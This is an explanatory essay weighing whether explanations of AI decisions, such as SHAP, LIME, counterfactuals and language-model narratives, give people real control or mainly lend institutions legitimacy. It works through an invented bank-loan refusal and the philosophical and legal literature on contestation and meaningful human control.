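# Whether explanations of AI decisions give people control or mainly legitimise institutions

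## What an explanation of an AI decision is, and what control would mean

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of what led a system to a given output, such as why a credit model scored an applicant below the line or why a hiring tool ranked one candidate under another. The research field that produces these accounts, explainable AI, grew because many of the most accurate models combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from them. Banks, employers, courts and public agencies now attach explanations to decisions about individual people, sometimes because the law requires it. Some people argue that these explanations let people understand, challenge and change decisions. Others argue that they mainly win acceptance for the institution that decides, and some critics would rather have institutions justify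 the whole system than explain individual outputs.

In an invented case, Anna asks a bank for a £10,000 loan. She earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000 elsewhere and has held her job for seven years, and her credit file shows one missed payment. The bank's model turns these four details into a score of 56. The bank lends only at 60 or above, so it refuses her. Anna has never missed a payment. The entry on her file belongs to somebody else, and she does not know it is there.

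### Four explanations of one refusal

The bank's formula starts from 64 points, adds half a point per £1,000 of income and one point per year in the job, and subtracts two points per £1,000 of debt and six per missed payment. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) classes a model like this as transparent, because a person can work through it by hand. For a model that nobody can work through, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Anna could receive any of four kinds, and the formula is simple enough that each one can be checked.

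A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. Anna's would look like this:

| Input | Anna | Average applicant | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | £12,000 | £9,000 | −6 |
| Income | £30,000 | £38,000 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Years in job | 7 | 5 | +2 |

The average applicant scores 67, and Anna's contributions add up to −11, which gives her score of 56. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the method used to calculate these contributions. SHAP starts from the average score, as if nothing were known about Anna, then reveals her inputs one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. The order can matter. If the bank forgave missed payments for high earners, the missed payment would lower Anna's score more if it were revealed after her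 low income than before it. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order, and four inputs have 24. When the score is a weighted sum of independent inputs, every order gives the same result, and each contribution is weight × (value − average).

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive way of dividing credit for a model's output among its inputs meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get no credit, and an input must not lose credit when the model changes so that the input matters more. Calculating the shares exactly can require evaluating every subset of the inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so software often estimates the shares.

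It is easy to overlook that the table compares Anna with the average applicant. The false entry took six points off Anna's score, but the table shows only three because the average applicant has half a missed payment.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another attribution method. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. The fitted sum approximates the model near Anna's case and may be badly wrong for an applicant unlike her.

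A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Anna's might read: "If your debts had been £10,000 instead of £12,000, you would have been offered the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements of this form, and showed how to compute them. The search holds the model *f* fixed and varies the applicant, looking for an altered applicant *x′* that makes this quantity small:

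λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises missing the target score *y′*, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant *x*. The software raises λ until the score comes close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing each change by the typical spread of that input and adding up the results. Suppose half of all applicants lie within £10,000 of the median income and half within £4,000 of the median debt. Raising Anna's income by £8,000 would bring her score to 60 at a distance of 0.8. Paying off £2,000 of debt would do the same at a distance of 0.5, so the search returns the debt repayment.

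The counterfactuals a search returns depend on how distance is measured. When Wachter and colleagues ran the search on law students' records with an unscaled measure, it returned impossible grade averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. The scaled measure left grades unchanged and altered the entrance exam score instead. It also changed two Black students' race to white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once. Anna would also have got the loan with an income of £38,000, or with a clean payment record, which would have put her at 62. If the bank's engineers exclude past payments from the search, reasonably, since nobody can change the past, she will never see the counterfactual about her payment record.

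A rule gives conditions that are enough for the outcome, almost whatever else is true. In Anna's case, an income of at most £32,000, debts of at least £12,000 and at least one missed payment lead to refusal. The rare exceptions are people with ten or more years in their job. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes an algorithm that builds such rules, starting with no conditions. It tries single conditions, samples cases that satisfy each, runs the model on them and keeps the condition that best preserves the original output. It then adds further conditions until the rule holds with high probability, 95% in the paper's experiments. On data from the website Lending Club, one rule needed only a FICO score (a widely used American credit score) of 649 or less to predict a bad loan.

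Finally, Anna might get a paragraph written by a language model:

> We could not offer you this loan because your score of 56 is below the 60 we require. The main reason is your existing debt of £12,000, which is above the average of £9,000. Your income and a missed payment also counted against you. Your seven years in your job counted in your favour.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes between using a language model to translate attributions computed by another method and using it to infer which inputs mattered. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied translation in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They gave five language models the three largest SHAP values for each refused applicant, along with the applicant's profile and typical values for accepted applicants. On a set of German loan records, the share of factors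 that the models' paragraphs correctly described as helping or hurting the applicant ranged from 60.5% for the small GPT-4o mini to 98% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most errors across the study's four datasets presented a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. In Anna's letter, an error of this kind would list her seven years in one job as a reason for refusing her.

A faithful explanation matches what the model computed. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe one explanation that did not, though a single case can't show how often this happens. An applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000. The explanation, written by a small language model, left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. It also said that three factors raised the risk when their attribution scores showed that they lowered it.

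Pratama and Tseng also found that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead people about the decision. Past defaults ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs in their model because the lender's internal loan grade already took them into account. A notice that followed the attributions exactly would leave the defaults out, even though they had helped to set the grade.

### What the applicant, the loan officer and the bank could each do

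Anna is the decision subject, the person about whom the bank decides. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two things she can want from an explanation, depending on whether she assumes the refusal is valid. If she wants recourse, she accepts that she is a poor risk today and pays off £2,000 so that the bank will lend to her. In contestation, she thinks the decision is wrong and wants the bank to review and reverse it without any change in her circumstances.

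Freiesleben and colleagues define "wrong" by the bank's own standard. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a person with features *x* repays, and τ the lowest probability at which the bank is willing to lend. By that standard, the bank should lend whenever *p*(*x*) > τ. It actually checks whether *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, where *p̂* is the model it trained and *x̃* is the data it holds. The two results can differ because the model is bad or because the data are. In Anna's case the data are bad, and her score is 56 based on her file but 62 based on the facts. In a stronger sense, the bank is wrong whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid. Even a bank that knew *p*(*x*) exactly would make errors of that kind, since a person with a low probability of repaying may still repay.

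The table, the rule and the paragraph are more useful to Anna than the counterfactual about her debt. All three mention a missed payment, so she would see immediately that something was wrong. The counterfactual is just as true of the model but gives no sign of the error. If she acted on it, she would spend £2,000 to make up for somebody else's missed payment.

The overseer is the official, clinician or employee who reviews an AI output and may override it, in this case a loan officer. The officer exercises control by catching wrong refusals and letting right ones stand. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME with this kind of reviewer in mind. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and can compare that with what doctors know about flu. Explanations can also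 lead to overreliance, which means following an AI output when it is wrong. A loan officer who reads a sensible-looking list of reasons may stop checking whether the missed payment was Anna's.

The bank controls the system itself. It chooses the data, the model and the threshold, decides what the loan officer may override, and can withdraw the system altogether. Explanations can help the bank find flaws in the system. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to predict the diagnosis, a problem that a list of influential inputs would reveal but accuracy figures would not. But most of the bank's control does not depend on explanations. If it lowered the threshold to 55, Anna would get her loan, and none of the four explanations gives her any say in that decision.

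### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers require more for control than the power to press a button. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the worry was that a person could approve a machine's actions without really governing them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control, which they intended to apply to civilian systems as well.

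The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Testing this means asking how the system would behave if the circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error, by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong feature. The bank's system fails in a similar way with Anna, because it does not respond to her record of paying on time, which is a reason to lend to her.

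To separate the kinds of reasons that might count, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are narrow and close to the action, while distal reasons lie further back. A system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. The bank's software correctly applies the rule "refuse anyone below 60", but in Anna's case this doesn't serve the rule's purpose of lending to people who will repay.

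The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Naming someone after the fact does not satisfy it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that the responsible person needs suitable training and a workable way to act on the responsibility. He discusses Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects a candidate on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system, when the recommendation came from the system's bias against Black women. Herbert signs the decision, but it is much less clear whether he is in a position to answer for it.

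Neither condition mentions Anna, and the reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers, its operators or the legislature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. So a bank could meet both conditions and still leave its applicants with no control. An explanation that helps the loan officer or the bank's engineers does not necessarily help the person whom the bank refused.

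### Feeling in control and having control

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority decides fairly and deserves compliance. Normative legitimacy is an authority's actual right to decide, whatever people believe. Researchers could measure perceived legitimacy by sending half of a bank's refused applicants an explanation and the other half a bare refusal, then asking them all whether the bank was fair. Their answers could not settle whether the bank is entitled to refuse people based on files it has not checked. The two kinds of legitimacy can move in opposite directions. An applicant might think better of the bank after reading a courteous paragraph about her debts, even if the bank had treated her indefensibly.

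People can also feel in control without being in control. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, point out that asking people how much agency they have measures only the agency they perceive. Their examples include the "close door" button in a lift and the button at a pedestrian crossing, which can please the person pressing them while having no effect. Lima and colleagues worry that explanations of consequential decisions give decision subjects a false impression of control, and that other people then hold them partly responsible for the result.

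Explanation also differs from justification, which is an account of why a decision, or the system that makes it, is right or acceptable. A bank that tells an applicant "Your debts lowered your score by six points" is explaining its decision. To justify it, the bank would have to argue that debts of that size predict default, that 60 is a fair cutoff and that it checks its files. A bank could faithfully explain a refusal it should not have made, such as one based on the applicant's neighbourhood, or refuse for good reasons and explain them badly.

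Whether Anna is satisfied with her letter therefore reveals little about control. Better evidence would come from comparing the actions of people who receive an explanation with those of similar people who do not, to see what the explanation enables people to do. Anna might find the false entry and get the refusal reversed, or pay off a debt and get the loan on her next application. The loan officer might override more of the wrong refusals without also overriding more of the right ones, and the bank might find and repair a fault in its data. Or they might all act as before, except that Anna is slightly less likely to complain.

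## The case that explanations give people control

Engineers who build a credit model want to know whether it works as intended. The people it scores have other questions, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions two: "Am I being treated fairly?" and how they could get a better outcome next time. Defenders of explanations think a true answer to either question enables a person to act, but they disagree about what she should be able to do and whether the institution owes the answer to her, the public or both.

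### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help a person understand why a decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what would have to change for the same model to give her the result she wants. They judge an explanation by what it helps her do, so she does not need to know how the model works inside.

Counterfactuals answer several objections that companies raise. Companies don't have to describe millions of weights to a lay reader, and a counterfactual reveals little about the formula and nothing about other customers. Wachter and colleagues therefore want institutions to send counterfactuals with every automated decision, favourable or unfavourable, even when an employee helped make it. They also suggest sending several, because the smallest change is not always the most useful one to know. A list that mentioned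 a clean payment record as well as the debt would have led Anna to the false entry.

How much an explanation helps Anna contest the refusal depends on the review that follows. If the loan officer corrects the data and runs the model again, or weighs the score against her objections, she can use the explanation to point to a wrong input or a doubtful inference. The explanation could also help if the officer ignored the model and decided afresh, although Wachter and colleagues think it would make no practical difference. The officer would find the same missed payment in the same credit file, and would probably believe it unless Anna knew to object.

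Anna's case is easy, though, because her file is wrong. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out that Wachter and colleagues' only example of using a counterfactual to contest a decision depends on inaccurate or missing data. If the file were correct and Anna wanted to argue that the bank punishes missed payments too heavily, she would need to know something about the bank's general rules.

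### Spotting a bad rule

Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. An explanation does not settle that by itself. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually make this judgement by intuition, comparing the rule they have been shown with what they know about the world and deciding whether it makes sense.

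Their main example comes from medicine. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because asthmatics kept an eye on their breathing and came to hospital early, and doctors, considering them high-risk, treated them faster. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would have confirmed the rule, but anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that relying on it was dangerous.

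Intuition works less well on rules that are merely strange. If the model had linked skin cancer to the outcome of pneumonia, few doctors would have known how to interpret it. In one study, employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The legal scholar Pauline Kim would make it unlawful to use such a pattern in hiring if it disadvantaged a protected group and nobody could sensibly explain why it worked. Selbst and Barocas reply that the choice of browser might reflect some genuine quality that nobody has identified. They also distrust the stories people tell to make sense of a rule. While writing about the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, they disagreed about which animal appeared in the snow, and they suspect that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

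For this reason they want institutions to document a model's development as well as its rules. But they think explanation is necessary, and quote Kim's observation that without it people cannot even begin to discuss whether a rule is acceptable.

### Self-advocacy and long-term plans

Doctors and regulators can make good use of a rule once they see it, but the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), is more concerned with individuals who face a powerful institution. She argues that they need "informed self-advocacy", the ability to present their interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within the institution. For this, they need to know the rules before a decision and, after it, how the institution applied them. A loan applicant could then prepare for the lender's rules, notice a mistake and hold somebody to account. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions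 to explain why they have their rules and how those rules produced a given result, though she does not ask for a trace of every calculation.

In *The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that recourse, which they define broadly as any dependable way of reversing an unfavourable decision, helps people make long-term plans. Buying a home or changing career takes years, and a person can sensibly commit to such a plan only if one unfavourable decision along the way is unlikely to end it. Recourse is therefore valuable even to people who never use it. If two applicants both get their loans, but only one could have got a refusal reversed, only she had good reason to build her plans around the money.

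Selbst and Barocas think that telling people how to get a better decision is worthwhile but limited. It teaches people the rules without examining whether the rules are good, and it shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from a system's designers to the people who suffer them. This is a fair criticism of recourse in the narrow sense. A bank that penalised applicants for their postcode could send each of them an accurate counterfactual explanation that they would get a loan if they moved. The criticism applies less to the right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends, which also covers the reasons for the rules. Somebody who needs a loan this year also benefits from knowing how to get one, whether or not the bank ever reforms its model.

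### Power that citizens can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that institutions owe explanations primarily to the political community as a whole. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. AI concentrates this power. For example, some American courts use a program called COMPAS when deciding whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that makes it could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could do that without going through the legislature or the courts.

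Lazar argues that good results do not make such power legitimate, just as they would not entitle a wise dictator to rule. An institution must also exercise power in the right way, within known limits and by proper procedures. And it must have the right to exercise that power, which he thinks comes from democratic authorisation. People must be able to tell whether it meets both conditions. To show why, he imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by computer, in secret, and keeps no record of their names. One of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. The constable truthfully claims to have been appointed, but you have no way to check. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

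He calls this the publicity requirement. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out what rules a system applied, what data its developers used, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, and who authorised its use. If publishing these details would let people game the system, elected representatives can examine them in private. An institution can meet the requirement without describing a model's inner workings or explaining every decision.

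In *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), Jocelyn Maclure reaches a similar conclusion from John Rawls's idea that those who hold power should justify its use with reasons that citizens with different outlooks can accept. Maclure argues that the law should require organisations to show they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

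On this view, an explanation can acceptably make an institution more legitimate in people's eyes, provided that the institution has earned it. Wachter and colleagues openly hope that explanations will build trust and make society more willing to accept algorithmic decisions. The test is whether an explanation could also have reduced that trust. Suppose a benefits agency publishes its rules and error rates, and outsiders check them and find them sound. People then trust the agency because of facts that bear on its right to decide, and they would have had reason to stop if the checks had gone badly. A polite letter that would read just as well after a wrong decision gives them no such basis for trust.

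Lazar's argument is strongest for governments and large online platforms, which set and enforce rules that people can hardly escape. It is less clear that one bank among many governs anybody, so Anna might do better to rely on Vredenburgh's argument.

### What sixty people wanted from a decision-maker

Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, put some of these questions to members of the public. In November and December 2019, they held five three-hour workshops of twelve people each, two in Germany and one in each of Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. After an hour's introduction to machine learning, the participants discussed invented cases in stroke diagnosis, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. For each case, they compared three systems that differed mainly in how much accuracy they gave up for explanations, appeals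 or oversight.

Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks and followed rigid criteria, but was largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They felt automated decisions left less room for flexibility and compassion. Woodruff and colleagues use the word "negotiability" for the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. An explanation provides only part of this. If Anna had borrowed the £12,000 to train as a nurse and was about to qualify, she would want to know that the debt counted against her. She would also want to tell someone who was free to take her training into account.

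The workshops involved sixty people discussing hypothetical systems, so they cannot show how common these wishes are. The researchers also exaggerated some of the trade-offs to get a useful discussion. Woodruff and colleagues modelled much of their material on earlier citizens' juries in the United Kingdom. Those jurors put accuracy ahead of explanation in healthcare but not in the other situations they considered, which suggests that people's priorities depend on the setting.

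Lazar has a plausible account of why medicine is different. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, and patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. A patient may therefore sensibly prefer a treatment that works to one that somebody can explain. Pre-trial detention offers no such reassurance, because once a judge detains a defendant, nobody can find out whether they would have committed a crime if released.

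### What contesting a decision is for

Courts give people a formal way to challenge decisions, and judges in some countries now use AI to summarise case law, profile litigants or predict outcomes. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) asks why litigants should be able to contest what these tools produce. Theories of procedural justice give different answers, and the kind of explanation a court should provide depends on which theory it accepts.

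| Reason for contestation | What the explanation must do | Whether it must be faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Help the litigant find a mistake in her own case | Yes |
| Respecting dignity | Give her reasons that she can argue with | A plausible approximation may be enough |
| Maintaining a relationship of equals | Make sense to her and help her express her concerns | Not necessarily |

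Economists of law judge error correction by its costs and benefits. Suppose a court decides 10,000 cases a year with an AI tool and gets 200 of them wrong. If explanations let litigants correct 50 of those errors, and each error costs society £4,000, the explanations are worth £200,000 a year. By this reasoning, the court should not provide them if they cost £300,000. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this approach. He held that a person with the law on her side is entitled to win, and that a wrong judgment does her a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot cancel. But he accepted that a society may decide democratically how much to spend on accuracy.

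An argument from dignity is that a litigant, as a reasoning person, should be able to take part in a decision about her own life, whether or not this changes the result. An approximate explanation may be enough for this, because litigants already argue with the reasons human judges state, even though judges don't disclose the moods or upbringing behind their rulings.

The relational view concerns how courts treat people as members of society. Under this view, courts must give explanations that ordinary litigants can follow. "Voice" also matters, meaning that the court listens attentively even when nothing the litigant says could change the outcome.

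Error correction is the only one of these values that requires the litigant to have any influence over the result. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that friendly but unfaithful explanations can become "procedural sedatives". They favour the relational view because it takes account of litigants who lack money, time or technical knowledge. But they add that courts must explain the individual case faithfully and help people contest it effectively.

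### Whether opaque systems can supply the reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that institutions can produce the explanations these arguments require. People want explanations so that they can judge whether a decision was fair, protect their autonomy and see whether a system harms society. To serve these purposes, an explanation must identify something that made a difference to the decision, at the right level of detail. Taylor gives the example of a mortgage applicant who learns that her lack of long-term loan history counted against her. She now knows what to work on, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she would also need to know why loan history matters. It might be a sign of how responsibly people use credit, or it might only correlate with wealth.

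Taylor thinks this is often too much to ask. Complex models may not yield reliable information about what made the difference to a decision. Nor do they have reasons, so it makes no sense to ask one to account for itself. The company that uses the model does have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Making every bank, hospital and police force disclose theirs would require far closer scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Taylor would rather judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works.

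The worry about complexity can be partly answered. Anyone who can run a model can change an input and see whether the output changes, however complex the calculation. Wachter and colleagues' method relies on this. But the result may be a long list of changes that would have altered the output, and it won't show why any of them matters.

Lazar points out that designing an AI decision system involves many value judgements, which explanations should bring into the open. To learn the reasons for those judgements, someone has to ask the people responsible, as an applicant can ask a bank's staff. Taylor is right that companies often refuse to answer, but their secrecy is a policy, and a legal right to an explanation is one way to change it. The burden on institutions would be considerable, but Lazar's version of the duty limits it, since an institution can often explain its system as a whole and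 needs to explain individual decisions only when asked.

For someone in Anna's position, information about outcomes is also a poor substitute for an explanation. Even if the bank treated every group of applicants fairly and had very few bad debts, her file would still contain somebody else's missed payment. Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy. Information about outcomes can reveal patterns across thousands of decisions that no applicant could see from her own letter, which is a good reason to collect it as well as explanations.

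### Whether AI decisions create a special right

In *Explanation and Agency* (2022), Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen think that people have a general right to an explanation of choices that they do not understand and that significantly affect their core deliberative agency, roughly their ability to reason about their own lives and act accordingly. They object to the idea of a special right to an explanation when a machine decides, because they think the same right applies whether the choice comes from a neural network or a hospital consultant.

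Defenders of explanation can accept this. Anna still has a right to an explanation, and so does an applicant whom a human manager rejected without giving a reason.

The comparison with humans can also be used to argue for expecting less of AI. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues criticise a double standard. Nobody can inspect the psychological causes of a judge's ruling, so it seems unfair to demand the equivalent from a model. Maclure replies that this compares a model with an isolated human mind, when human decision-makers work inside institutions. A judge has to hear both sides and state reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. Lazar likewise wants to know what procedure an institution followed and what evidence it used, which officials can explain without analysing their private motives. If a court replaced part of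 a judge's work with software and could no longer answer these questions, litigants would lose explanations that they could get before.

The scale of automated decisions also matters, even if the right is the same for all of them. A careless loan officer affects the applicants they handle, while a fault in the bank's model can affect applicants at every branch at once. Metikoš and van Domselaar make this point about courts and conclude that litigants have a greater need to contest AI tools effectively when judges use them widely.

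## The case that explanations mainly serve the institution

Many arguments for explaining AI decisions borrow from courts and public agencies, where officials have long had to give reasons. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) asked whether giving reasons achieves the same things when software makes the decisions. They found that when people decide, giving reasons improves decisions, supports due process, respects human agency and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. In their view, the explanations that machines generate for the people affected achieve only the last of these.

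### What reasons do when people decide

Having to give reasons can improve a decision, even if nobody reads them. A judge who must write an opinion works more slowly, and sometimes finds she cannot justify the ruling she first favoured. An official who knows that somebody might ask for reasons has an incentive to avoid decisions that would be hard to defend.

Basic due process gives people a right to notice and a hearing before an authority infringes their rights. A claimant who knows why an agency stopped her benefits can respond to the agency's actual reasons and judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. If she appeals, the court has a record to review.

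Giving people reasons also respects their agency, because it treats them as able to weigh and criticise an argument. This matters even when no appeal is possible, which is one explanation for why supreme courts publish their reasoning.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues use "authority" to cover accountability, legitimacy and guidance. Officials have to answer to colleagues and superiors for the reasons they give. People accept a ruling more readily if they can see that somebody considered their arguments. A stated reason also guides later cases, because an agency that gives a reason for refusing one claim has more or less committed itself to refusing similar ones.

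In *Lost in Translation* (2023), Wasserman Rozen and colleagues use juries to work out the main legal purpose of giving reasons. Jurors decide some of the gravest cases, yet they seldom have to explain a verdict, and sometimes the law forbids them to. The researchers suggest that the law can do without jurors' reasons because it already restrains jurors by making them argue with one another until they agree. They infer that the main purpose of reason-giving is to restrain human discretion. If so, a duty to explain loses much of its point once a machine replaces the human.

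### What survives when software decides

Anna's bank runs the attribution software after the model has calculated her score, so the attribution has no effect on the score. The prospect of a complaint might make a loan officer check her file more carefully, but it can't change how the model processes it.

The doubts about due process are more practical. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues regard the output of SHAP or LIME as a clue that an expert must follow up to find the real cause of a result. They doubt that most people could read the charts these methods produce. They also point out that the explainer and the recipient have conflicting interests, since Anna wants the bank to reverse a refusal that it would like to uphold. On human agency, they question whether software can acknowledge anyone's dignity but leave the matter to philosophers.

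Authority is different, because an explanation can win trust whether or not anyone was under pressure to decide well. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, which could write coherent explanations even for wrong answers. But they think only part of authority survives when AI makes the decisions. Accountability depends on a decision-maker who fears criticism, and guidance depends on one who feels bound by their earlier explanations. Only perceived legitimacy remains. The institution can still persuade people that it decides fairly, but it has lost some of the habits that used to make its decisions fair.

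One of their examples is a study by Claudia Goldman and Ronit Bustin, which tested explanations in a simulated self-driving car as a way to make passengers more comfortable, so that they would not take over the driving. This is a sensible aim if the car drives well, but when the car is about to make a mistake, a comfortable passenger is less likely to take over than a nervous one.

Explanations could still improve automated decisions, because people design the system. Suppose the bank's model used postcodes. An engineer who knew that thousands of refused applicants would read "you lost nine points because of your postcode" would have a good reason to take the postcode out. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence developers and auditors in this way, though they want to see evidence of it. Even if it happens, the effect differs from the one on a judge, who has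 to think about each litigant. The engineer thinks about the rule once, before launch, and can improve it without anybody looking at Anna's file.

The complaint that explanations offer only clues is also less serious when someone uses an explanation to contest a decision than when the explanation has to serve as a full legal justification. "Missed payment" is only a clue, but it is enough for Anna to know to check her bank statements.

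Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider explainable AI valuable to engineers and do not want to abandon it, but they object to treating its output as fulfilling a legal right.

### Who gets the blame

Lima and colleagues focus on what happens after an AI decision harms someone. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argues that blaming people means responding to the reasons they acted on. Software that produces reasons looks as if it acted on them, so people may blame the software and overlook the company that built it. In one study that Lima and colleagues cite, participants blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

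They also worry about decision subjects. Once the bank has told Anna that she would have got the loan with £2,000 less debt, a second refusal begins to look like her own fault, because she knew what to do and didn't do it. She also starts to resemble the person that the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires, someone who understands the system and can answer for its effects.

The resemblance is superficial. Anna knows one change that would have altered one decision, but she does not know how often the model is wrong or how it treats people with different files. She also neither designed the system nor chose to use it. The explanation does not help meet the tracking condition either, because the bank's software did not take her record of paying on time into account before the explanation and still does not. If she pays off the debt, she adapts to a rule that still does not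 respond to any objection she might have. Lima and colleagues add that applicants cannot act on some explanations at all. An applicant who is told that she lacks collateral, for example, may have no way of getting any.

A company might welcome the confusion. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally doubtful decision. They also give an example from American employment law, in which workers who allege disparate treatment, or deliberate discrimination, have to prove it. If a company gives each rejected candidate an explanation, the candidates appear well equipped to do so, even though they don't control the system and probably don't understand it.

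The law could hold designers liable regardless of whom the public blames. Lima and colleagues favour strict regulation of this kind, but they warn that public opinion influences lawmakers and that liability rules conflicting with it may slow the adoption of useful systems.

A more basic objection is that knowing how to get a better result does not normally make a person responsible for the rules. A driver who knows the speed limit can avoid a fine, but nobody thinks she is to blame if the council set the limit too low. Recourse is a narrow but real power, and a bank can describe it honestly. Whether people make the mistake that Lima and colleagues fear is a factual question that the studies they cite do not settle, because those studies measure blame for AI systems whether or not the systems give explanations. A direct test would describe the same wrongful refusal to two groups, mention a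 counterfactual explanation to only one, and compare how much each group blames the applicant.

### Insincere by design

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that LIME and similar methods present the reasons of a simple approximation as if they were the reasons for the decision. This criticism would hold even if nobody misplaced the blame. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", but add that they don't mean the software intends to deceive.

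They illustrate this with an imaginary law school that admits students using only their college grades and their score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. On invented data for 150 applicants, a simple formula misclassifies nine and a small neural network misclassifies six, so the school has some reason to prefer the network. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. To explain a rejection, the school draws a straight line that follows the curve as closely as possible near a given point.

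The line works well for typical applicants but can be badly wrong for unusual ones. An applicant with an excellent LSAT score of 175 who relied on a line fitted to the middle of the group would think that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires about 3.4. The school could draw a new line for every applicant, as LIME does, but then two rejected applicants who compared explanations might find that each would have got in under the other's rule.

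Babic and Cohen compare this to a court clerk explaining a judge's parole decision. A prisoner who was refused parole asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through the judge's decisions from that morning, notices that everyone released had earned a high school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that he needed one. Perhaps everyone released had also volunteered for a clean-up scheme, which would fit the decisions just as well. The clerk has found a pattern without knowing whether it influenced the judge. Babic and Cohen call the result "a kind of moral sedative". Campaigners could also waste time attacking the judge's reliance on diplomas when she had never considered them.

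The comparison is unfair in one respect, because LIME runs the model on thousands of altered copies of a case, whereas the clerk cannot make the judge decide again with one fact changed. If a diploma made no difference to the model, the results would tend to show it. Two lines fitted at different points on a curve can also have different slopes and both be accurate. The explanation becomes deceptive when someone presents a local approximation as the general rule.

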